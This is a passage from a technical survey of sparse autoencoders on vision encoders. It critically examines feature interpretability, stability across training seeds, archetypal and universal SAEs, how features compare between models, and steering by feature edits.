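Text is made of words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so researchers can list which ones activate a feature. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, they can count how often it fires on Arabic characters and how often on anything else. Images have no such vocabulary. A patch is an arbitrary square that may contain half an ear and some sky, and changing the patch size changes the contents to be labeled.

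Abstract features in text are harder to check, because a highlighted word may mean little without the sentences around it. Templeton and colleagues therefore had a language model rate how well a feature's description fit each example, on a scale from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means the description is unrelated to the passage, 1 means it fits the passage but not the highlighted words, and 3 means it fits those words cleanly. People can often see what a set of images has in common without reading anything, but they may name the wrong shared element. Pictures of tennis balls, for example, also share rackets, courts and players.

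Predicting where a feature activates is slow even with images. In Chiaburu and colleagues' survey, participants took 25 minutes on average to describe two features and predict their activations.

Large sets of labelled attributes exist for images, such as those of birds, and Klotz and colleagues point to an existing dataset, SUB, that swaps one bird attribute for another. But controlled edits are easier in text. Replacing "dog" with "cat" leaves every other word unchanged, whereas an image generator may also alter the background. Klotz and colleagues had to discard most of the scenes they edited.

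### Do the features beat simpler methods?

A feature can be easy to name and still be less useful than a simpler tool. This has been the main dispute about language-model SAEs since 2025. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, summarise two large negative studies:

- Kantamneni and colleagues tested 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the language model's own activations, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.
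- Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and just asking a language model, detected the concepts better than SAEs did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model write about a chosen concept.

After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues argue that both studies start from a concept the researcher already has in mind, and that SAEs are most useful when the concept is unknown. In one of their examples, researchers studying which news headlines attract readers trained an SAE on headline embeddings, picked the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and people rated them as more helpful.

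An unreliable feature does less harm when it is used to suggest hypotheses than when it is used as a detector. If a feature suggests that headlines about protest attract readers, researchers can label the headlines directly and test the idea without using the feature again. But if the feature is used to detect protest headlines and misses half of them, it has failed at its task.

The distinction explains the results well, but it isn't a strict rule. An earlier title of the paper advised using SAEs "not to act on known concepts", but the 2026 version drops this advice and acknowledges a growing number of positive results for that use. Peng and colleagues attribute the weak detection results to a reconstruction containing less information than the original activation. This can't be the whole explanation, because a sparse code could still make a concept easier to learn from a few examples, so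 tests with few examples are more informative.

Vision results partly follow the same pattern. Klotz and colleagues found that linear probes beat small sets of SAE features at detecting known attributes. But *ConceptScope* (2025), which uses SAEs to look for bias in image datasets, reports an F1 of 0.72 for detecting visual attributes, better than methods that caption each image and have a language model assign the labels. Captions often omit details, so these methods are a weaker baseline than a probe. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on SAE features from ImageNet photographs and found that they also worked on sketches and artistic renditions. Judging whether the SAE helped requires a comparison with a classifier trained on the raw embedding.

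Joseph and colleagues suppressed SAE features for written words to protect CLIP from misleading text. This worked slightly better than a purpose-built defence on one benchmark and worse on two. Prompting, one of the strongest alternatives to SAEs in the language studies, can't change what an encoder such as DINOv2 represents, because the encoder takes no instructions. SAEs may therefore have fewer strong alternatives in vision.

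Vision SAEs have also led to the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues have in mind. Few people would have thought to train a probe for a feature that fires everywhere in an image except on the rabbit, but Fel and colleagues found such features in DINOv2 by examining which features its classifier used. The headline study is stronger evidence for SAEs as a discovery tool because it compared the suggestions drawn from SAEs with those from other methods.

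## Does training again give the same features?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same settings usually learn different dictionaries if their random starting values differ. A feature for rabbit ears that appears in one run but not the next may therefore reflect the run more than the encoder. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem in vision models and proposed a remedy, the archetypal design used for the DinoVision dictionary.

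### Measuring stability

The atoms of a dictionary have no fixed order, so comparing two runs means pairing their atoms first. Fel and colleagues look for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total cosine similarity, then average over the pairs:

$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i \cdot v'_{\pi(i)} .$$

Identical dictionaries score 1, and unrelated ones score a little above 0 because the pairing picks out chance resemblances. Two sets of 2,000 random directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions would score about 0.1.

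Fel and colleagues trained each SAE four times on ImageNet activations, changing only the random seed. TopK SAEs on DINOv2 scored about 0.5. Changing 5% or 10% of the training data gave similar results.

A score of 0.5 can arise in very different ways. Half the atoms might recur exactly while the other half are new and perpendicular to every atom in the first run. A researcher could then keep the recurring half and trust it. Or every atom might have turned by 60 degrees (the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5), and the researcher could keep none of them.

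Fel and colleagues favour the first reading, though only "as a first approximation". They don't publish the distribution of similarities that would settle it, but they give two individual values. The best-matched pair of atoms in the TopK runs has a similarity of 0.993, so the atoms can't all have turned by 60 degrees. The second most important "rabbit" feature in one run has a similarity of only 0.58 with its counterpart in another, an angle of about 55 degrees. That atom neither recurred nor became perpendicular, so the truth for DINOv2 is probably some mixture.

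The evidence is better for language models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. A feature counted as reappearing in a run if that run had an atom with a similarity to it of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). With K = 64, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. So an average can hide a large group of features that reappear reliably, at least in GPT-2.

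### Archetypal SAEs

Each atom in an archetypal SAE is a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. It therefore lies within the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every activation, whereas an atom in an ordinary SAE can point in any direction.

Learning a weight for each of 250 million patch tokens would be impractical. Fel and colleagues therefore group the activations into 32,000 clusters with K-means and use only the cluster centres. Each centre is itself an average of activations, so an average of centres still lies in the hull. The dictionary is

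$$D = WC + \Lambda ,$$

where the rows of $C$ are the fixed centres, each row of $W$ holds one atom's weights, and $\Lambda$ is a small deviation that training can also adjust. The strict version has no $\Lambda$. The relaxed version limits its length to a chosen $\delta$, which lets atoms move slightly outside the hull of the centres. This matters because averaging removes extremes, so the centres don't reach the corners of the original hull, and perfect reconstruction would need those corners.

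The results below are for DINOv2, with 2,000 features and codes that are 90% zeros. The last column gives the average similarity between an atom and the real activation closest to it. The results table includes the relaxed version but not the strict one. Fel and colleagues show separately that the relaxation brings reconstruction up to TopK's level.

| Method | R² | Stability | Similarity to nearest activation |
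|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Convex matrix factorisation (an older method) | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Relaxed archetypal, on top of TopK | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.94 |

On these figures, the relaxed version is as stable as the older methods, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The plain ReLU SAE is also more stable than TopK but reconstructs less well. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same trade-off in GPT-2, where 81% of a ReLU SAE's features were stable at about the same sparsity as the K = 64 dictionary.

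### Classifier directions and collages

A stable dictionary can still be a bad one, so Fel and colleagues added two benchmarks.

The plausibility benchmark uses the class weight vectors of networks trained to classify ImageNet, which are directions the network certainly uses. For each class, Fel and colleagues find the atom that aligns best with its vector, then average the alignments. With about 32,000 features, the scores are:

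| Network | TopK | Strict archetypal | Relaxed archetypal (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Vision transformer | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The advantage depends on the number of features and on δ. With 512 features on ConvNeXt, the relaxed version with δ = 1 scores 0.12, below TopK's 0.17. The high scores may also have a simpler explanation in how the classifier was trained. Training a classifier moves its representations of images in a class towards that class's weight vector, so a cluster centre made up mostly of rabbit images may align with the "rabbit" vector before the SAE is trained. Scoring the untrained centres would show how much SAE training adds.

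For the other benchmark, Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of collages, each image combining four objects such as gems, cocktails or flowers. Each set has 9 to 20 different objects, and the SAE has exactly as many features as the set has objects. For each object, they find the single feature and threshold that best predict whether the object is in the image. On DINOv2, the average accuracy is 81% for TopK, 95% for the strict archetypal SAE and 94% for the relaxed one. The gaps are similar on SigLIP, ResNet-50 and the label-trained vision transformer.

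TopK's 81% is worse than it sounds, because always answering "absent" is right 80% of the time when an image shows four of 20 objects, and 56% of the time when it shows four of nine. The archetypal SAEs clearly separate the objects. But dictionaries of 9 to 20 atoms are much smaller than the overcomplete ones people use in practice, so the result may not carry over.

### What the constraint can miss

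Suppose "dog" is the direction (1, 0), "collar" is (0, 1), and collars appear only on dogs. The activations are then (0, 0) for an image with neither, (1, 0) for a dog without a collar, and (1, 1) for a dog with one. If each dictionary atom must be a weighted average of activations, no atom can have the direction (0, 1). The nearest available direction is (1, 1), so the dictionary gets an atom for "dog with collar" and none for "collar". The missing atom doesn't increase reconstruction error, because (1, 0) and (1, 1) reconstruct every activation perfectly.

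Subtracting the mean changes this. If the three cases are equally common, the mean is (2/3, 1/3), and after subtraction the hull contains the point (0, 1/3), which does point towards "collar". In general, the mean lies inside the hull, so once it becomes the origin, the hull extends in every direction in which the data vary. The constraint then limits an atom's length but not its direction. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which includes subtracting the mean. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that neither the public notebook nor the library contains this step.

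The collages partly test this worry because no object ever appears alone in them, and the strict version still did best. However, that benchmark measures when features fire, and a feature can fire at the right times even if its atom points in a mixed direction.

The atoms' similarity of 0.94 to real activations is a less obvious warning sign. If an activation is the sum of ten perpendicular atoms of equal strength, its similarity to each of them is only 1/√10, or about 0.32. An atom that nearly equals a whole activation therefore looks more like a typical patch than like one of the concepts in it. Fel and colleagues count the high similarity as a strength because it keeps atoms close to the data.

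### Does the stability come from the starting point?

Brzozowski and Chung object to the stability result itself. In the archetypal SAE, $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so each atom starts at its own cluster centre. Every run uses the same centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training begins. A high score at the end shows that they haven't drifted far apart, whereas the TopK runs started from unrelated directions and had to converge on the same atoms. Using the same seed for every run would also make a TopK SAE perfectly stable.

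To separate the two effects, they took Fel and colleagues' published example notebook, which uses DINOv2 patches from rabbit pictures, and started an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centres. They report a distance, and the table lists stability, which is 1 minus that distance.

| SAE | Starting atoms | Stability | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.57 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.76 | 54.2% |
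| TopK | The same cluster centres | 0.93 | 57.0% |

When TopK starts from the centres, it is more stable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructs better. It was also more stable on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs from random starting weights on that model. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from an atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.35 for these SAEs, compared with 0.17 for TopK, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

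They also found that cosine similarity can overstate how closely atoms from different training runs match when those atoms stay near the data. Two DINOv2 cluster centres have an average similarity of 0.30 whatever they represent, and subtracting the mean reduces this to about zero.

This is strong evidence that the shared start explains most of the published gain. It isn't quite conclusive for vision, because the DINOv2 test used a single image class and one set of hyperparameters, and the random-start test used only a language model. Brzozowski and Chung also did not rerun the plausibility and collage benchmarks, and they leave open whether the constraint has other benefits. TopK started from cluster centres would be the right control for those benchmarks too. A shared start is useful for rebuilding the same dictionary later, but it can't show that the recurring features belong to the encoder.

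To make runs more consistent, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, force the dot product of each feature's encoder weights with its atom to equal 1. This removes some of the freedom that lets runs diverge. It made dictionaries from different seeds more alike in Gemma 2, but they haven't tested it on images. Gerasimov and colleagues pool features from several SAEs trained on GPT-2, keep those that recur most often, and use them to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructs activations about as well as a normal SAE.

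### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about ordinary SAEs. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true, so that a fixed set of "atomic" features generates every activation. They then prove that a dictionary too small to hold all of them still recovers the most common ones. If atom $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of inputs, and the atoms are numbered from most to least common, a good dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ whenever

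$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j ,$$

for some constant $C$. The sum is the average number of active atoms per input that fall outside the $m$ most common. If it were 0.1 and $C$ were 1, the guarantee would cover only atoms active on at least 10% of inputs. That is a weak promise for most concepts, although in simulations the SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees. The proof also needs the right number of active features, and atoms that don't always occur together.

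The theory predicts that many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on embeddings of 90 million texts from two large models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 73% of the features for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions, the overlap was at most 15% and usually about 1%. In both tests, common features were more likely to match than rare ones.

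Neither test involves images. Gemini-embedding-2 accepts images as well as text, but Peng and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text. They do show, in a side demonstration, that colour features learned from text also respond to images.

### Can both results be right?

The two results can both be true, partly because they measure different things. Fel and colleagues average similarity over all atoms, including rare ones, while Peng and colleagues count matches above a threshold. Suppose 37% of atoms recur with a similarity of 0.95 and the rest have partners at 0.3. The average is then 0.54, the same as the TopK score on DINOv2, even though more than a third of the atoms are easy to find again.

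Dictionary size also affects the share of matches. An atom from a dictionary of 4,096 has up to 131,072 candidates to match in the larger ones. Two dictionaries of equal size may each have room for a different selection of the less common concepts, while a much larger one can hold both selections. When Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, the share of matches fell to between 26% and 59%. Those dictionaries were also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, but the results are much closer to what we'd expect from the DINOv2 score.

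The number of active features is another likely cause. If "90% sparse" refers to all 2,000 features, the DINOv2 dictionary in the table above has about 200 active per token. Peng and colleagues used 32 to 128, with embeddings four or five times as wide. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after 1 billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable across seeds with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. If image encoders behave similarly, many published vision dictionaries have too many active features per token for most features to recur across seeds.

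Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for why some features don't recur across training runs. In GPT-2, these unstable features fire less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%), and removing them harms the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Yet the unstable features from different runs span nearly the same subspace. In an artificial example, they put 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in every run but divided up the plane differently each time. In GPT-2, about 8% of features were still unstable even after training on 10 billion tokens.

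Nobody has done the matching experiment on an image encoder. It would involve training TopK SAEs on DINOv2 patches with several seeds, sizes and values of K, all from random starts, and plotting each atom's best similarity against how often its feature fires. If the common features recur and the rare ones don't, the atomic theory extends to vision and the 0.5 comes mostly from averaging the two groups. If the common features also turn by 50 or 60 degrees, the theory fails for vision. Until then, anyone who relies on a particular vision feature can train a second SAE from a different random start and look for it. It may be possible to check without a second run, since *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses six statistics from a single run to predict which features will recur, and ranks a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

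## Do different vision models share features?

Researchers can compare two dictionaries for the same encoder atom by atom, because the atoms in both are directions in the same space. They can't compare a DINOv2 dictionary with a SigLIP dictionary this way. The Base-size versions of both encoders have 768 dimensions, but the coordinates of one have no relation to those of the other, so the angle between a DINOv2 atom and a SigLIP atom is meaningless. Researchers have to compare the features by the images they respond to.

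A comparison between models also has to distinguish whether both represent a concept, meaning that it can be read from their activations, from whether they use it equally. An SAE's cut-off can make a difference in strength look like a missing concept, as with CLIP's image-only and text-only features.

### One code for three models

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a single SAE on three models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. Each model has its own SAE encoder and decoder, but all three share one code of 6,144 features. Every feature therefore has three atoms, one in each model's space. Training uses patch tokens from the final layer and repeats these steps:

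1. Run the same images through all three models, and resize DINOv2's grid of tokens so that each token covers the same 16-pixel square in every model.
2. Pick one model at random and compute a TopK code from its activations.
3. Reconstruct the activations of all three models from that one code, each with its own decoder.
4. Add up the three errors, and update the SAE encoder and decoder of the model picked in step 2.

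If model $i$ is picked, the loss for a patch is

$$\sum_{j} \lVert x^{(j)} - \hat{x}^{(i \to j)} \rVert ,$$

where $x^{(j)}$ is model $j$'s activation and $\hat{x}^{(i \to j)}$ is what model $j$'s decoder makes of model $i$'s code. A code computed from SigLIP must therefore also work for DINOv2, which is possible only as far as SigLIP's activations predict DINOv2's.

The models predict one another to some extent, since R² was positive for every pair. A shared code is somewhat less accurate than separate ones. The universal SAE explains 77% of the variance for DINOv2, 61% for SigLIP and 59% for the label-trained transformer, compared with about 80%, 70% and 70% for separate SAEs.

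### How often the features fire together

Thasarathan and colleagues use two measures of how widely the models share a feature. For the first, firing entropy, they count how often the feature fires in each model and convert the counts to shares $p_i$. The entropy is

$$-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i .$$

A feature scores 1 if it fires equally often in all three models, log 2 / log 3 (about 0.63) if it fires equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it fires in only one. The distribution of scores had peaks at 1 and at about 0.6. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features, about one in six, were at the top of the scale, and few scored below 0.2. On a dataset of textures, a third group appeared, made up of features that fire in only one model, so the share of universal features also depends on the images.

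Firing entropy compares only how often a feature fires in each model. A feature that fires on 1,000 patches in each model scores 1 even if it never fires on the same patch in any two models. The second measure, the co-fire proportion, is the share of a feature's firings in one model that occur on patches where the feature fires in all three. It is between 50% and 80% for roughly the 100 most important features and gradually declines for less important ones. The averages are 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the label-trained transformer and 27% for DINOv2.

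DINOv2's lower figure can't show that the other two models share more concepts with each other, although Thasarathan and colleagues take it as a sign that they do, because a co-fire always involves all three models. Suppose a feature co-fires on 100 patches and fires on 300 in SigLIP and 400 in DINOv2. The proportions are 33% and 25%, and they differ only because the feature fires more often in DINOv2.

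They also report that widely shared features contribute more to the reconstruction. A feature's number of co-fires correlates with its contribution at r = 0.63, or 0.89 among features with at least 1,000 co-fires. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a feature that fires often has more chances to co-fire and also has a higher average strength, which they use to calculate its contribution.

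### Shared and unshared concepts

The researchers show eight of the 100 most important features, including yellow, blue, thin wiry objects, birds against the sky, bolts, dog faces without the eyes, and the open jaws of animals. The jaw feature also fires on human jaws in photographs of celebrities, although the SAE was trained only on ImageNet.

Low-entropy features are particular to one model. Those that fire only in DINOv2 respond to lines running towards a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, uphill slopes, the tops of boxes and the brims of domes. These are consistent with the depth cues that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that these features come from DINOv2's training, which matches different crops of the same image. Features that fire only in SigLIP combine pictures and writing. One responds to star shapes and the printed word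 "star", and another to musical instruments and musical notes.

A shared feature needn't mean exactly the same thing in each model. For each model, Thasarathan and colleagues generated an image that activates the feature as strongly as possible. For simple patterns such as curves, DINOv2's images had much larger shapes than the other models' images. For a feature that fires on brown grass in photographs, some models' generated images also contained birds.

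### Does the training create the agreement?

The loss used to train a universal SAE favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct the activations of three models lowers the error more than one that helps with a single model. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards concepts that all the models have learned. Because the dictionary was trained in a way that favours shared features, the count of 1,000 universal features doesn't estimate what proportion of each model's concepts the others have.

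A single feature can also reduce the loss by combining different concepts that tend to occur together. Suppose SigLIP has a direction for railways and DINOv2 has one for converging lines. Photographs of railways usually contain converging lines, so a feature with a "railway" atom in SigLIP and a "converging lines" atom in DINOv2 would reduce the error. It would often fire on the same patches in both models, so it would look universal.

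Work on language models has found the same bias in crosscoders, which merge the outputs of several SAE encoders into one code and reconstruct every model's activations from it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) attributes the bias to the joint loss, which favours shared features over exclusive ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that the overestimate arises when the models' activations differ a lot, as those of DINOv2 and SigLIP do. According to *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), an L1 penalty can cause the opposite error by making shared features look specific to one model.

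As a control for joint training, Thasarathan and colleagues looked for the universal features in SAEs trained on each model alone. They paired the atoms one to one and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. They found matches for 38% of the features in the label-trained transformer, 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP, compared with none for random vectors. The 1,000 features that co-fire most had a higher average similarity, at 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for the label-trained transformer and 0.40 for SigLIP. The most widely shared features are therefore the least likely to be products of joint training, at least in DINOv2.

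Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the unmatched features may be concepts that separate training misses. But two ordinary TopK SAEs trained on the same DINOv2 activations from different random initializations have an average similarity of only about 0.5. A low match rate may reflect this variation, so the comparison needs a second separately trained SAE as its baseline. Another useful control would be to train a universal SAE on mismatched images, so that the models never receive the same patch, because any features that still looked universal would be artefacts.

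A third control uses artificial data whose underlying factors are known. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of activations, with some factors shared by both activations and others present in only one. Training to reconstruct each activation from the other's code recovered the shared factors without erasing the unshared ones. This shows that joint training does not have to destroy differences, though the data came from a simple linear process.

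### Forcing the models to use the same features

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, go further and design the SAE to use the same features for different models. They train on DINOv2 and on CLIP's image and text encoders, using captioned photographs from Open Images. For each photograph, they add up the three SAE encoders' outputs for every feature, select the 64 features with the highest totals, and use only those 64 in all three codes, though a feature's strength can differ between models. They also train the SAE to reconstruct each model's activations from the other models' codes.

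The agreement score compares how often each label occurs among the 50 images that most activate a feature in each model. It ranges from 0, when the label counts have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. The table gives averages over 8,192 features.

| Version | Agreement of labels |
|---|---|
| Shared selection, cross-reconstruction | 0.80 |
| Shared selection only | 0.73 |
| Cross-reconstruction only | 0.26 |
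| Neither | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | 0.22 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the shared selection. Suppose the outputs for one feature are 6 in CLIP's image encoder, 5 in its text encoder and 0.2 in DINOv2. The total of 11.2 may be enough to select the feature, so it becomes active in DINOv2 too, though DINOv2's output alone would probably have been too low to select it. Every model's top 50 images also come from the same pool. A score of 0.80 is therefore weak evidence that DINOv2 would have detected the same concepts without CLIP.

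The reconstruction results have a similar problem. Codes from CLIP's image encoder explain 56% of DINOv2's variance, but the features in those codes were chosen partly using DINOv2's own activations.

The universal SAE's 0.22 may also understate the method's ability. It explains only 11% of DINOv2's variance in this comparison, compared with 77% in Thasarathan and colleagues' own experiments. It was designed for patches from three image models, but one of the three models here processes text.

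Even so, a common code lets people search DINOv2's image representation by typing a word, although DINOv2 has no text encoder. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues multiply the code of a class name by DINOv2's code for a picture and trace which parts of the picture raise the result. On COCO scenes, the highlighted regions overlapped the right objects by 14.3% on average, close to the 15.7% for CLIP's own image–text similarity. When features were selected separately for each model, the overlap was still 12.9%. The two kinds of selection differ much less on this test than in their agreement scores.

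The shared selection has mixed effects on how well each model's code reconstructs its own activations. R² falls from 73% to 66% for CLIP's image encoder and from 87% to 73% for its text encoder, but rises from 7% to 69% for DINOv2. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also applied the method to ten encoders at once, including SigLIP and several language models.

### Translation without matching features

A single similarity score can mix up different kinds of agreement between two models. Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish two kinds. *Translation* means that one can compute a code from one model and decode it into a good approximation of the other model's activation. *Concept consistency* means that the same feature fires with the same strength in both codes.

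A universal SAE can translate between models without using the same feature for the same concept in each. Suppose that early in training, DINOv2's SAE encoder puts zebra stripes in feature 5 and SigLIP's puts them in feature 9. Each decoder can then learn a "stripes" atom for both features, so the code from either model decodes correctly for both. The loss does nothing to merge the two features. By firing entropy, feature 5 would look specific to DINOv2 and feature 9 specific to SigLIP, although both models represent stripes.

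So a universal SAE can undercount shared concepts as well as overcount them. One sign of undercounting is a "DINOv2-only" feature with nearly the same DINOv2 atom as a "SigLIP-only" feature, since the two are probably one concept.

Dhimoila and colleagues tested several methods on the same three types of model that Thasarathan and colleagues used. They combined tests of whether classifiers and edits based on one model's features carry over to another's into their scores. The translation score also includes reconstruction.

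| Method | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Universal SAE | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Crosscoder, merged code | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Crosscoder, one model at a time | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Coupled SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The coupled SAE, their own proposal, adds a penalty for differences between the codes of matching images. It needed few such pairs. The version in the table uses them for only 1 in 100 images and otherwise only matches the overall distributions. Matching the distributions without any pairs gave a consistency of zero.

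The crosscoder results show that a merged code can hide differences between models. The crosscoder's consistency is high when every model contributes to the code but falls to zero when each SAE encoder is used alone. SPARC's shared selection also combines evidence from all the models, so the same test would show how much each one detects by itself.

The score of zero for separate SAEs is less informative. An SAE's features have no fixed order, so the score would be near zero even if both SAEs had learned the same concepts.

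Human judgments give the alignment scores modest support. Dhimoila and colleagues showed participants the top images for a feature in one model and two sets of images from another model, then asked which set came from the matching feature. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high for features with good alignment scores as for those with poor ones. For instance, if people were right 60% of the time on poorly aligned features, they would be right 69% of the time on well-aligned ones.

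### Comparing concepts found separately

The other way to avoid the pressure towards agreement is to find each model's concepts separately and compare them afterwards. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond Scalars* for four Base-size vision transformers: CLIP, DINO, MAE and one trained on labels. They used clusters of activations rather than SAE features. A cluster can have any shape, so the method doesn't assume that concepts are directions.

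Alignment measures how far two models agree on which patches belong together. Suppose one model puts four patches into the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the other into {1, 2}, {3} and {4}. The models agree on five of the six pairs of patches and disagree only on patches 3 and 4, so the alignment is 5/6, or 0.83. The actual measure also allows a patch to belong partly to a group.

The models were more alike in the first half of their layers than in the second. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the models learn similar basic features and then specialise for their training tasks. This is plausible, but some of the drop in similarity may be noise from the clustering, because clustering the same activations twice also gave less consistent results in later layers, where alignment between the two runs levelled off at about 0.84 for most models.

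DINO and MAE, both trained without labels or text, were more similar to each other than to the other two models. Vielhaben and colleagues also compare individual clusters, because an average like this can't distinguish models that share half their concepts exactly from models that share all of them roughly. In layer 6 of DINO and MAE, clusters for blurriness and zebra stripes matched closely, but those for vertical textures and for fountains and fog matched poorly.

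However, the distance they use for single clusters can make rare ones look shared. Two clusters that each contain 1% of the patches and have none in common disagree on about 4% of pairs, while two that each contain 20% of the patches and share nine tenths of them disagree on about 8%. The unrelated clusters look like the closer match, so a short distance means little unless the clusters are similar in size.

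### Accidents and national symbols

Stevens and colleagues also trained separate dictionaries on ImageNet for CLIP and DINOv2, both at layer 11 of 12, and compared the images that activate their features. One CLIP feature fires on photographs of car accidents, on crashed planes and on cartoons of crashes. They found no such feature in DINOv2's dictionary, where several features respond to visual details such as crumpled metal.

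CLIP also has features for countries. One fires on the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols, but not on the similar-looking Belgian flag. Another fires on American symbols and on a portrait of George Washington, but not on one of Louis XIV. Stevens and colleagues argue that captions train CLIP to group things that look different but mean something similar, and that training on images alone doesn't do this. The SigLIP feature that fires on both star shapes and the word "star" is consistent with this.

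The CLIP features are good evidence that CLIP represents these concepts, but the evidence that DINOv2 lacks them is much weaker. Stevens and colleagues chose the examples by exploring the dictionaries and chose the training settings by inspecting the resulting features. A second SAE trained on DINOv2 from a different random initialization might include an accident feature. DINOv2 might also represent accidents too weakly for the SAE to give them their own feature, or through a combination of features that each look unremarkable alone.

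Researchers could test this more directly by training a linear probe on DINOv2's activations to recognise accidents in photographs and then trying it on cartoons. If it worked, DINOv2 would represent accidents across styles even though its dictionary has no feature for them. If it failed while a probe trained the same way on CLIP succeeded, the models themselves would differ, not just their dictionaries. Captions might still not be the cause, because CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different images. Isolating the effect of captions would take two encoders trained on the same images, one with captions and one without.

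## Can a feature steer an image encoder or the language model that reads it?

Setting a feature's strength by hand can change what CLIP recognises in an image or what a multimodal chatbot writes about it. But many features have little effect, and features that look interpretable aren't much more likely than others to steer well.

### The edit and the reconstruction error

Steering replaces the strength $z_i$ of one feature in the code of an activation $x$ with a chosen value $\alpha$, usually on every token of the image. There are two versions, which differ in what happens to the reconstruction error:

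$$x' = \hat{x} + (\alpha - z_i)\,v_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad x' = x + (\alpha - z_i)\,v_i .$$

The left-hand version passes on only the decoded activation. The right-hand version adds back the error $x - \hat{x}$, as Stevens and colleagues do, so the token changes only along one atom. Without the error, the token also loses everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. An SAE with an R² of 78% removes 22% of the variance, even when $\alpha$ equals $z_i$ and the edit should change nothing.

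Passing on a reconstruction can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this with adding only the edit to the original embedding, using zero-shot classification with CLIP ViT-B/32. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the original embeddings gave 56.6% accuracy. Three variants that passed on a reconstruction gave between 31% and 39%, while adding only the edit gave 58.1%.

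The paper's edit multiplies all of an image's active features by the same factor. The paper shows that this is equivalent to pushing the embedding away from the average embedding and adding a multiple of the reconstruction error. Pushing the embedding away from the average doesn't require an SAE, so the small gain isn't evidence that the individual features are useful.

Adding the error back can prevent an edit from fully removing a concept. If the SAE captures only part of "knife", the rest is in the error and stays in the token when the feature is set to zero. Some recent work on multimodal models still keeps the original activation. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), for example, adds only the effect of the edit, to avoid losing information in the SAE's reconstruction.

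### Edited embeddings turned into pictures

In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (2024), Daujotas experimented with an image generator and showed that one can combine many edits, for example to transfer a subject, mix in one property of a style, or remove something. Daujotas also found a way to preview a feature's effect on the output. For many features, this effect matched the images that activate them.

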